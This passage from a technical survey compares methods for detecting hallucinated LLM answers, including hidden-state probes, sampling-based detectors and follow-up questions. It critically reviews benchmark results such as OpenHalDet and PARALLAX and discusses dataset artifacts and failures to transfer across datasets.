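where *h* is the answer's vector, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the marked answers get probabilities close to their labels. Suppose *h* had only two numbers, (0.2, −0.5), with *w* = (3, −2) and *b* = −0.4. Then *w*·*h* + *b* = 0.6 + 1.0 − 0.4 = 1.2, and the probability that the answer is false is 0.77. In Llama 3.1 8B the vector has 4,096 numbers, so the probe has 4,097 values to learn. With only a few dozen marked answers, it can easily fit accidents of the training set.

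How well a probe detects false answers also depends on which layer it reads. *Empirical Analysis of Internal Hallucination Detection in Quantized LLMs* (2026) fitted logistic probes at different depths of two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using the hidden state of the last token instead of an average. The probes separated true answers from false ones best at 50 to 70% of the way through the network, and a smaller test on a 7-billion-parameter model gave the same result. The researchers supplied one right and one wrong answer to each question instead of having the models write the answers.

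Four well-known probes differ in which hidden states they read and what they originally learned to predict.

| Probe | What it reads | Original training target |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Hidden states of the statement or answer | Human-made true/false labels |
| MIND | The last token's state and the average over the answer | Labels that the method creates automatically |
| Semantic entropy probe | States at single tokens, such as the one just before the answer | The semantic entropy of several sampled answers |
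| PRISM | States produced under a prompt meant to bring out truthfulness | True/false labels |

The semantic entropy probe is the hidden-state method most similar to sampling. Training it requires repeated sampling, but the trained probe estimates from a single answer how much further samples would disagree. In their original forms, neither this probe nor MIND needs anyone to mark answers true or false, so *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) describes MIND as unsupervised.

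### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

The broadest comparison is OpenHalDet, which Li and colleagues released in June 2026. It applies 16 detectors to 17 datasets that cover question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, summaries, mathematics, science, programming, tool use and multilingual reading. The four main models are Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. For each question, the model gives one main answer, which every detector judges, and five more samples for the methods that need them. GPT-4o-mini marked the main answers against reference answers, and the researchers left out abstentions. They used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They also fitted MIND and the semantic entropy probe on true/false labels, so all four probes in the table above are supervised in this comparison.

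The next table gives the AUROC of the best detector at each level of access for some of the tasks.

| Task and model | Best black-box | Best gray-box | Best white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.737 | 0.760 | 0.820 |
| Question answering, Qwen3 8B | 0.626 | 0.769 | 0.809 |
| Retrieved documents, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.730 | 0.802 |
| Tool use, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.788 | 0.832 | 0.932 |
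| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.810 | 0.798 | 0.841 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 0.701 | 0.773 | 0.755 |
| Multilingual reading, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.738 | 0.720 | 0.727 |

A white-box detector scored highest in 25 of the 32 combinations of task and model. However, this count favours white-box access because it compares the best of eight white-box methods with the best of only four black-box ones. Even if all the methods were equally good, the highest of eight noisy scores would tend to exceed the highest of four.

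Averaging over all the methods at each level of access gives almost the opposite impression. On Llama 3.2 3B, the averages were 0.661 for black-box methods, 0.665 for gray-box and 0.659 for white-box. These averages say little about the value of access, since a developer with the weights would use a good probe and ignore the bad ones. A fairer comparison chooses one method and keeps it for every task. Averaging each method's overall scores on the four main models gives this ranking:

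| Method | Access | Uses true/false labels | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | White-box | Yes | 0.755 |
| MIND | White-box | Yes | 0.753 |
| PRISM | White-box | Yes | 0.721 |
| Self-evaluation (probability that the model calls its answer correct) | Gray-box | No | 0.698 |
| Perplexity (from token probabilities) | Gray-box | No | 0.682 |
| Semantic entropy probe | White-box | Yes | 0.682 |
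| SelfCheckGPT with a contradiction classifier | Black-box | No | 0.655 |
| EigenScore | White-box | No | 0.624 |
| Stated confidence | Black-box | No | 0.608 |
| Semantic entropy | Gray-box | No | 0.599 |
| HaloScope | White-box | Partly | 0.598 |
| ICR Probe | White-box | Yes | 0.595 |
| CCS | White-box | Only to set the direction of the score | 0.587 |

SAPLMA beats the best text-only sampling method by 0.10 and beats self-evaluation, which asks the model one extra question about its own answer, by 0.06. So for a user who can see token probabilities, self-evaluation was the strongest alternative to a probe, ahead of repeated sampling.

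The sampling methods may be able to do better than they did in OpenHalDet, which leaves out the most accurate version of SelfCheckGPT, the one that asks a language model yes/no questions. Semantic entropy scored 0.79 in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, who drew ten samples where OpenHalDet draws five. OpenHalDet also weights each sample by the probability of its whole text. Two long answers with log probabilities of −40 and −45 get weights of 0.993 and 0.007, so the first almost entirely determines the result. This probably hurt semantic entropy most on tasks with long answers, such as mathematics, where it scored 0.51 on Llama 3.1 8B. The version of semantic entropy that counts the answers in each group would avoid this problem.

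The probes were not at their best either, because SAPLMA and MIND read the final layer by default, although other experiments found the clearest signal in earlier layers. The researchers also reverse a detector's scores if it ranks true answers above false ones on the test set. This keeps every method at 0.5 or above, which mostly helps weak methods.

### Trivia and popular misconceptions

Probes should have their largest advantage on errors that a model repeats in every sample. OpenHalDet allows a rough test of this, because TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions are more likely to cause such errors than TriviaQA's factual questions. This table compares the best detector that uses internals with the best one that doesn't (black-box or gray-box).

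| Model | TriviaQA, without internals | TriviaQA, with internals | TruthfulQA, without internals | TruthfulQA, with internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.663 | 0.753 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.917 | 0.713 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.666 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.861 | 0.886 | 0.689 | 0.790 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.858 | 0.871 | 0.732 | 0.834 |

The average advantage from internals was 0.02 on TriviaQA, which tests plain factual recall, and 0.11 on TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, comparing five samples worked slightly better than any probe. The TruthfulQA scores are less precise because the test set is small. With 154 test answers from Llama 3.2 3B, the 95% interval is 0.67 to 0.82 for the best probe and 0.57 to 0.76 for SelfCheckGPT. But internals did better on TruthfulQA in all five models.

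This pattern could arise because hidden states expose errors that sampling misses, or because the hidden states of an answer also contain information about the question. A probe trained on several hundred TruthfulQA answers could learn that the model tends to be wrong about superstitions, for example, without detecting anything about the answer itself. A classifier trained on the same labels but given only the questions would show how much of the advantage comes from this. OpenHalDet has no such baseline, and none of its black-box or gray-box methods uses labels.

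### What the extra accuracy costs

Probes run much faster than sampling methods. Li and colleagues timed the detectors on Llama 3.2 3B with up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. The probes SAPLMA and PRISM took an average of 4.6 and 4.8 seconds per dataset, about the same as computing perplexity. Most sampling methods took between 433 and 444 seconds, nearly a hundred times as long, because they generated five more answers per question. Self-evaluation took 174 seconds. These times depend on the hardware and answer length.

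These times don't include labeling the answers, and the same runs suggest that a probe can easily lose its lead when labels are few. The runs used at most 100 examples per dataset, so a probe had about 60 labeled answers to learn from. SAPLMA's average AUROC was 0.58, MIND's was 0.63 and PRISM's was 0.68, all below perplexity at 0.77 and SelfCheckGPT at 0.77 to 0.79. With the full training sets, SAPLMA scored 0.73 on the same four datasets and perplexity scored 0.67. The small runs are very noisy, though, with about 20 test answers per dataset. Even perplexity, which learns nothing from labels, changed by 0.10 between the two runs.

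Shamsi (2026), in *Density Ridge Selective Prediction for LLM and VLM Hallucination Detection*, describes the same trade-off. Sampling methods need no labels, but their quality plateaus. Supervised probes score higher on data like their training data but get much worse when labels are scarce. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a more optimistic result for probes with few labels. Its method reduces the activations to a few dimensions, averages them separately for right and wrong answers, and classifies a new answer by which average is closer, so it has far fewer values to learn than an ordinary probe. On GPT-2, a small, old model, it reached 89% of its full-data accuracy with 25 labelled examples.

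### Is the gain from labels or from access?

The top three methods in the OpenHalDet ranking have two advantages over sampling, which are that they read hidden states and learn from labeled answers. Methods that read hidden states without using labels offer one way to separate the two.

CCS (contrast-consistent search) is the purest example. It turns each question into a pair of opposite claims, such as "the answer is right" and "the answer is wrong", and records the hidden states for both. It then trains a probe whose outputs for the two claims, *p*₁ and *p*₂, should behave like the probabilities of opposites. The training minimizes

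(*p*₁ − (1 − *p*₂))² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small when one of them is close to zero, which prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The formula doesn't refer to truth, so the probe may learn any other property that differs between opposite claims. The probe's average AUROC in OpenHalDet was 0.587, the lowest of all the methods.

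HaloScope looks for the main directions along which the hidden states of unlabeled answers vary, guesses whether each answer is false from its position along them, and trains a classifier on these guesses. Although OpenHalDet's version used true labels to choose the number of directions and the cut-off for the guesses, it averaged only 0.598. EigenScore combines access with sampling by measuring how widely the hidden states of the five samples are spread. It scored 0.624, below the 0.655 of a method that compares the same samples as text.

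Access without labels therefore gave no advantage over sampling in these tests. The best results came from training on labels and reading the hidden states themselves, as SAPLMA does. Even with the same labels, ICR Probe, which reads a summary of how attention and hidden states change from layer to layer, scored only 0.595.

### Supervised detection from the outside

The remaining case is a detector that has labels but no access to hidden states. Xue and colleagues found that labels add almost nothing when the detector's only input is how well the samples agree. Labels might help more with a richer input. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) get such an input by asking the model questions about its answer.

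After the model answers, QueRE asks it about 50 short yes/no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?", and records the probability of "yes" for each. These probabilities, together with the model's confidence before and after seeing its answer, form a vector. A linear classifier trained on answers marked correct or incorrect then uses the vector to predict whether the answer is correct. This is the same procedure as building a probe, but with replies instead of hidden states. The classifier doesn't depend on the model judging itself honestly, because a question is just as useful if the model says "yes" to it more often when it is wrong. Replacing the questions with unrelated text still gave some useful information, though usually less.

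The researchers compared it with a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token, trained on the same labels, and with two label-free sampling methods. The table gives AUROC on questions with free-form answers.

| Questions and model | Follow-up questions | Hidden-state probe | Agreement among 10 samples | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama 3 8B | 0.948 | 0.652 | 0.531 | 0.633 |
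| Natural Questions, Llama 3 70B | 0.953 | 0.712 | 0.629 | 0.666 |
| SQuAD, Llama 3 8B | 0.949 | 0.699 | 0.534 | 0.521 |
| SQuAD, Llama 3 70B | 0.894 | 0.707 | 0.528 | 0.501 |
| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 | 0.676 | – | 0.670 | 0.706 |
| Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 0.678 | – | 0.696 | 0.688 |
| SQuAD, GPT-3.5 | 0.690 | – | 0.664 | 0.529 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o-mini | 0.711 | – | 0.720 | 0.525 |

On the Llama models, the follow-up questions beat the probe by 0.19 to 0.30. This margin is far too large to accept as a general result, because the same method was only about level with counting agreement on the two GPT models. On Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, a single question about the model's confidence after answering was enough to reach 0.85. The SQuAD scores also count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so a classifier could do well by recognizing answers in the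 wrong format. The probe may also be weak, since supervised probes in OpenHalDet reached about 0.92 on similar trivia questions with a similar model, although Belikova and Rykov stress that scores from different datasets are not directly comparable.

Results are more even on tests where the model only has to choose an answer or give a label. Across five such datasets and three Llama models, the hidden-state probe scored higher in nine of the 15 cases and the follow-up questions in six. The probe's lead was clearest on recognizing hateful text, where it scored 0.96 to 1.00 and the follow-up questions scored 0.79 to 0.86. On HaluEval, the only one of the five datasets about hallucination, the follow-up questions scored higher for all three models, though by only 0.002 for the largest.

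Sam and colleagues also trained a classifier on the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. In the 15 tests with fixed answers, its AUROC was always within 0.025 of the hidden-state probe's. That makes sense for a probe on the last layer, because the model computes its logits directly from that layer's vector, and the full list of logits contains practically everything in the vector. No commercial interface in the study provided the full list of probabilities, and the researchers had only the top five for the GPT models. Part of the white-box advantage could therefore disappear if companies returned more probabilities, even if they kept the weights secret.

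Follow-up questions can work with text alone, because a user can estimate the probability of "yes" by asking the same question several times. In a test on GPT-3.5, replacing the true probabilities with such estimates lowered AUROC by less than 0.02. However, asking 50 questions ten times each would take 500 short calls. With token probabilities, the method takes little compute. On Llama 3 8B, all 50 questions took 0.89 seconds per example, compared with 2.44 seconds for semantic entropy. About ten questions took 0.17 seconds and already gave an AUROC of 0.90 on SQuAD.

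### False names and dates in long answers

The detectors described so far give one score to a whole answer, but a user reading a biography or a legal summary needs to know which details are false. Repeated sampling is hard to use for this because ten long answers to the same prompt may mention different people and dates, so there is often nothing to compare.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. They focused on entities, such as names, dates and citations. To get training text, they extended the 2,280 prompts of LongFact with LongFact++, a new set ten times as large that covers specialized topics, famous people, scientific references and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then found the entities in each answer and marked them as supported or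 not.

The probe is logistic regression on a single token's hidden state, at a layer 95% of the way through the network, and an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Training has to deal with the fact that an entity may contain only one wrong token. In "born in 2002", for instance, only the last digits may be false. The loss therefore has two parts,

(1 − ω) × (error on every token) + ω × (error on each entity's highest-scoring token),

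and ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. The probe first learns from all tokens, and later needs to raise its score for only one token in each false entity. A second version also trains LoRA adapters, which adjust the hidden states to make the probe's task easier.

| Test and model | Best token-probability measure | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.760 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
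| LongFact, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Medical questions, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On long answers, the linear probe beat semantic entropy by 0.13 to 0.27, a much larger margin than most in OpenHalDet. But on short trivia answers from the 8-billion-parameter model, a simple measure of the spread of token probabilities, which needs no training, beat the probe. So the advantage of reading hidden states depends heavily on the kind of text, and long answers are closer than short ones to how people use chatbots.

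Training on labels again accounts for an unknown part of the margin. The main probes learned from about 25,000 annotated answers, while the alternatives in the table used none. The labels also contain errors. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the annotation procedure caught 81% and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The same procedure produced the training labels and the LongFact test labels, and it counted an entity as false whenever the search found too little information. A probe could therefore score higher by flagging obscure names, including real ones.

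Even the best probe is far from reliable. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the true entities, the LoRA probe on the 70-billion-parameter model caught 72% of the false ones on LongFact, compared with 39% for semantic entropy. If 200 of 1,000 entities were false, the probe would correctly flag about 145, wrongly flag 80, and miss about 55.

### Whose hidden states?

Obeso and colleagues also tested each probe on text that a different model had written. The open model that the probe is attached to processes the text as if it had generated it, and the probe scores the resulting hidden states. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on that model's own text. Probes on larger models did better regardless of which model had written the text.

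Most of the probe's accuracy seems to come from what a trained reader can tell from the text. If the probe needed the private state of the model that produced the answer, such as its uncertainty while choosing a name, it should do much worse on another model's text, but it does not. The method would then require access to some capable model, while the model being checked could stay closed. The remaining 0.02 to 0.04 is a rough estimate of what the answering model's own hidden states add in this test.

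However, this approach needs a capable model to read the answers. Stack-Sánchez, Alvarez-Carmona and López-Monroy (2025), in *NLP_CIMAT at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, trained classifiers on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B as it read other models' answers, and compared them with GPT-4o prompted with three examples. Both had to mark the false passages. The score was the amount of text that was both marked and actually false, divided by the amount that was either. On English text, GPT-4o scored 0.43 and the hidden-state classifier 0.17, below the 0.35 from marking everything. In Spanish, the scores were 0.52 and 0.11. The researchers warn that the two models differ too much in size for a fair comparison of the methods. But a user who only wants to catch errors may do better with a much stronger model and a good prompt than with the internals of a weak model.

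### Errors the model repeats

Several studies report that hidden states have the largest advantage when a model is confidently wrong. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tested five models that describe medical images. ReXTrust, a detector that reads hidden states, beat methods that don't by an average of 0.195 in AUROC. On LLaVA 7B, one of the five, ReXTrust reached 0.80, while every other method scored between 0.46 and 0.56, close to guessing. The models often invented the same finding in every sample and gave it a high probability, so neither sampling nor token-probability measures could reveal the error. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial questions, found a similar gap with three text models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Hidden-state probes kept an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, while the best alternatives fell to between 0.55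 and 0.63.

Some repeated errors leave no such trace. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026) distinguishes false answers that a model makes up without relevant knowledge from those based on a misleading association learned in training. The made-up answers produced hidden states clearly different from those of correct answers, but the hidden states for answers based on misleading associations largely overlapped with those of correct answers, because in both cases the model was recalling something from training. The study concludes that hidden states mostly show whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) likewise argues that methods such as EigenScore, which measure the geometry of hidden states, fail on errors that the model makes consistently.

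These findings don't necessarily contradict the good results in medicine and finance. A model can invent the same answer every time without recalling anything, and a probe could catch that. It would have much more difficulty catching a misconception that the model learned as firmly as a fact. If so, the probes' lead on TruthfulQA may come more from learning which topics often prompt false answers than from detecting the misconceptions.

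*The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GHOST, a detector meant to cover both types. Its main signal is instability in the model's internal processing, which suggests confusion. Its second is hidden states that settle unusually early in the network, which the researchers associate with stubborn errors. A classifier takes these measurements together with the output probabilities. On four datasets covering finance, retrieved documents, general hallucinations and factual questions, GHOST beat earlier white-box methods. The researchers call its accuracy only "competitive" with black-box methods, but it used over 90% less computation, about the reduction one would expect from generating one answer instead of eleven.

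## Do the detection results survive fair tests and new domains?

Most of the probes that beat sampling were tested on the dataset they were trained on. A probe can do well on such a test by learning how false answers are worded in that dataset, or which of its topics the model gets wrong. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for this problem in 22 detection methods. They ran all 22 on Llama 3.3 70B and a few on 11 other open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, using six datasets. They concluded that much of the reported progress comes from how the benchmarks are built.

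### Prompts that contain the answer

In four of the six datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of questions about legal cases), the prompt contains both a true and a false answer. The model writes neither, so it doesn't have to be mistaken or even unsure. But its hidden states represent the text it has read, so a probe can learn to tell true answers from false ones by their wording.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured how much wording alone reveals about whether an answer is correct, using a text-similarity score that needs no model. The score represents each answer as a list of word weights, with rarer words weighted more heavily, and takes the cosine between two lists. The cosine is 0 if the answers share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. This control had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.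 They suspect an artifact wherever a detector fails to beat the control by at least 0.05.

The paper's formula for the control compares a question's false answer with its true one, which would give both answers the same score. Presumably the control instead compares the answer being judged with the reference answer, so a true answer copied from the reference automatically scores 1. A high score on this control shows that the text contains a shortcut, but not that a particular probe uses it.

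The better evidence comes from repeating a test without the supplied answers. DRIFT, the researchers' own probe, averages the hidden states over an answer at four layers, computes how the average changes between each pair of layers, and fits a logistic regression to the changes. On HaluEval, it scored 0.96 with the supplied answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own. The drop fits the finding of Namjoo and colleagues that six surface features, mainly length, identify HaluEval's false answers almost perfectly. Some of the drop may instead occur because a model's own mistakes are subtler than the false answers ChatGPT wrote for the dataset. But 0.62 is still closer to what a user would get, because users want to check answers that the model has written.

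### What remained without the artifact

The other two datasets are meant to avoid the problem. HaluBench has questions from several fields, with labels from an automatic evaluator. RAGTruth has answers based on supplied passages, with labels from human annotators. The table gives AUROC for some methods on Llama 3.3 70B and includes TruthfulQA, where the control was weakest.

| Method | Reads | Trained on labels | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
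|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | Yes | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | Hidden states | Yes | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| PRISM | Hidden states | Yes | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Activation variance | Hidden states of 10 samples | Yes | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| HaloScope | Hidden states | No | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Self-evaluation | Token probabilities | No | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text of 10 samples | No | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
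| Text-similarity control | Text | No | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

On HaluBench, the supervised probes still scored much higher than every method that doesn't use labels. Averaged over 12 models, SAPLMA and DRIFT both scored 0.88 and SelfCheckGPT scored 0.56. The newer and more complicated probes did no better than SAPLMA, which dates from 2023. DRIFT compares layers, but simply joining the hidden states from the same layers worked equally well.

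The control's score of 0.77 makes the HaluBench result harder to interpret. A chart in the same paper shows the control at about 0.50 on freely generated answers, which would mean that their wording contains no useful cues. If 0.77 is correct, HaluBench also contains cues in the text, and the probes score 0.14 higher than the control.

### Where the paper disagrees with itself

Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and they call the dataset an unsolved benchmark for detectors that read activations. But their own results include 0.39 for PRISM and 0.78 for activation variance, both outside that range. The 0.78 matters more because it conflicts with their claim about detectors that read activations. Activation variance samples ten answers per question, measures how much each number in the hidden states varies among them, and trains a classifier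 on these variances. If 0.78 is right, combining repeated sampling with white-box access and labels worked on a dataset where each alone had failed.

The method's score of 0.27 on TruthfulQA is also odd. The researchers explain that a model repeats popular misconceptions confidently, so its hidden states vary little when it is wrong. They add that reversing the scores would give 0.73. But a classifier trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers should have learned the right direction without this reversal.

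Other figures conflict too. DRIFT scores 0.55 on MedHallu in the main results and 0.89 in a table that checks the highest scores. The paper lists DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval as free of the artifact, although the control scored higher. The repeated HaluEval test and the earlier work on surface features both support the finding that supplied answers inflate scores, so that finding doesn't depend on these figures. The paper's ranking of individual methods is much less secure.

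### RAGTruth with more labels

Other researchers have done far better on RAGTruth. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, trained a logistic regression on 15,090 of its labelled answers and tested it on another 2,700. The probe used the hidden states of a separate open model as it processed the passages, the question and the finished answer. They tried four models in this role, and the AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89. Earlier methods that used the answering model's own hidden states had scored 0.80 to 0.86, though they were tested on answers from one model at a time.

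The amount of training data may explain much of the difference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on about 400 of their 500 RAGTruth examples, while each hidden state of Llama 3.3 70B contains 8,192 numbers. Rathmayr and colleagues found that even with 15,090 answers, an unrestricted probe overfit, scoring 0.09 to 0.20 higher on the training set than on the test set. They reduced the gap to about 0.01 by first compressing each hidden state to 512 numbers.

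The labels could be another cause. RAGTruth's annotators judged answers written by six models, including GPT-4. If *PARALLAX* had Llama 3.3 70B write new answers but kept the old labels, the labels wouldn't apply to those answers, and almost any detector would score near chance. The paper doesn't make clear which answers the probes were run on.

*Grounding Probes* also comes close to making a comparison that OpenHalDet lacks, between a probe and a text-only detector trained on the same labels. LettuceDetect, a small language model that Kovács and Recski had earlier fine-tuned to mark unsupported passages, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on the same test answers, only 0.015 to 0.030 below the probes. At the default threshold, it balanced missed errors and false alarms better than any of the probes. Averaging its score with the best probe's raised the AUROC to 0.924, so the two detectors seem to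 catch partly different errors.

So labels seem to account for most of probes' advantage over sampling on this dataset. But the scores may overstate how well both detectors work, because the test mixes answers from six models. GPT-4 wrote unsupported content in 9% of its answers and weaker models did in more than half of theirs, so a detector can score higher by recognising a weak model's style.

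### Why SelfCheckGPT scored so low

SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.655 in OpenHalDet, but 0.54 to 0.56 in *PARALLAX*. Both studies used the version with a contradiction classifier. *PARALLAX* drew ten samples and OpenHalDet drew five, so too few samples can't explain the lower scores in *PARALLAX*.

One possible cause is the temperature setting, which controls randomness. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state in their technical notes that they generated all text at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable token. Ten samples would then be nearly identical and could hardly contradict each other. This would also explain why INSIDE, which measures the spread of hidden states across several samples, scored exactly 0.50 on four of the six datasets. But activation variance also depends on differences among ten samples, and it could not have reached 0.82 on HaluBench if the samples were identical.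 The main text calls the samples random, so the temperature of zero may apply only to the main answers.

The task also affects how well SelfCheckGPT works. Manakul and colleagues tested it on text that the model itself had written. When a dataset supplies the answers, SelfCheckGPT compares the model's samples with text that someone else wrote, so a true answer with unfamiliar wording can look like a contradiction.

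### From one dataset to another

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested whether probes generalize by training DRIFT on each of six datasets and applying it to all six. In the table, rows are training sets and columns are test sets.

| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.640 | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.725 |
| MedHallu | 0.489 | 0.401 | 0.482 | 0.531 | 0.507 | 0.327 |
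| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.518 | 0.595 | 0.480 | 0.522 | 0.586 |
| Legal | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.496 | 0.478 | 0.464 | 0.346 |
| RAGTruth | 0.452 | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.307 |
| HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.595 | 0.481 | 0.522 | 0.804 |

The 30 scores on a different dataset average 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Only the probe trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench scored above 0.61. Three other probes scored 0.31 to 0.35 on HaluBench, so they tended to rank true answers as more suspicious than false ones, which is worse than having no detector because users would trust the wrong answers.

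This table also needs caution. Its scores for training and testing on the same dataset are lower than in the main results, at 0.80 instead of 0.91 for HaluBench. The scores of the probes trained on TruthfulQA and on HaluBench also differ by at most 0.001 on four of the six test sets, which is hard to explain unless something went wrong.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), an earlier study by Orgad and colleagues, supports the general conclusion with different models and datasets. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ten datasets covering subjects such as trivia, mathematics, common sense and film reviews. They trained a probe on the hidden state only at the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The probe worked very well when trained and tested on the same dataset. With Mistral 7B Instruct, it scored 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.92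 on mathematics, while the best measure based on the model's outputs scored 0.75 and 0.71.

Most of these probes still beat guessing on other datasets, but Orgad and colleagues found that they rarely beat the lowest output score among the tokens of the exact answer, a measure that needs no training. The exceptions were mostly probes transferred between tasks that use similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense. The researchers concluded that models have many separate signals of truthfulness, each tied to a skill, rather than one general signal. A user who can see token probabilities would have gained almost nothing from a probe trained on another kind of task.

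Detectors built from single neurons have the same weakness. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) uses six subject areas to test small groups of neurons whose activity predicts false answers. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a subject and 0.563 across subjects.

But transfer can succeed between similar tasks. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), a neuron-based probe for Gemma 3 4B trained on TriviaQA scored 0.721 on open questions from Google searches, while a probe trained on those questions scored 0.702. The TriviaQA probe also scored 0.868 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, though training on biomedical questions would have given 0.969. All three datasets ask for short facts from memory, so the subject changed much more than the task, which fits the idea that the signals are skill-specific.

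A probe also has to be trained on the model whose hidden states it reads. In a small test in *CHORD* (2026), SAPLMA and semantic entropy probes fell to almost random accuracy when researchers moved them between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B. The three models' hidden-state vectors have the same length, but the same position in a vector can represent something different in each model. Developers who replace their model therefore have to train a new probe.

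### One direction for each dataset

The geometry of the hidden states helps explain these failures. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. They averaged the hidden states of true answers and of false answers, and took the difference as a direction:

δ = average for false answers − average for true answers

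Scoring each answer only by its position along δ gave an average AUROC of 0.834, while a logistic regression on all of the roughly 4,000 numbers gave 0.952. The single direction therefore achieved about three-quarters of the logistic regression's improvement over chance (0.5). None of the 12 more complicated designs tested did better than the logistic regression.

Removing δ from every hidden state lowered detection to 0.499. For a linear probe this result is almost guaranteed, so it is not strong evidence that nothing else matters. Suppose true answers average (1, 2) and false ones (1.6, 2.8). The difference is (0.6, 0.8), and removing the part of each vector that lies along it leaves both averages at (−0.32, 0.24). A linear probe works mainly by finding a direction in which the averages differ, and after the removal there is none. The score of 0.834 is therefore better evidence for the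 importance of δ than the drop to 0.499.

More important for transfer, δ points in a different direction for each dataset. The absolute cosine between two datasets' directions averaged 0.12, so they were nearly perpendicular on average. When Lee and colleagues adapted probes to a new dataset using 500 of its examples, the probes averaged 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on that dataset from the start.

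Lee and colleagues suggest that different kinds of error have different directions. As evidence, they split TruthfulQA into halves with different question categories and found a cosine of 0.85 between the halves' directions. But the same people wrote both halves and kept a similar style for the true and false answers throughout, so directions based partly on style would also agree. Length can't explain the agreement, because it scored at most 0.61 on any of the datasets, but other habits of wording might, such as opening true answers with "No".

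All of these measurements used supplied answers, as did the *PARALLAX* tests with inflated scores. Lee and colleagues also tested the direction learned from supplied answers on 817 TruthfulQA answers that Qwen2.5 7B wrote itself, where it scored 0.477. It was almost at right angles to the direction for the model's own errors. A developer who trains a probe on a ready-made list of true and false statements may therefore get a detector that doesn't work on the model's own answers, even if the questions stay the same.

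### Recall is easier to detect than truth

Probes may also fail because hidden states contain no general signal of truth. Cheang and colleagues concluded in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* that hidden states track recall more than truth. In their example, a model has often seen "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" together. This association helps it complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but can also lead it to say that Obama was born in Chicago. Both answers come from the same kind of recall, unlike a guess about an unknown person.

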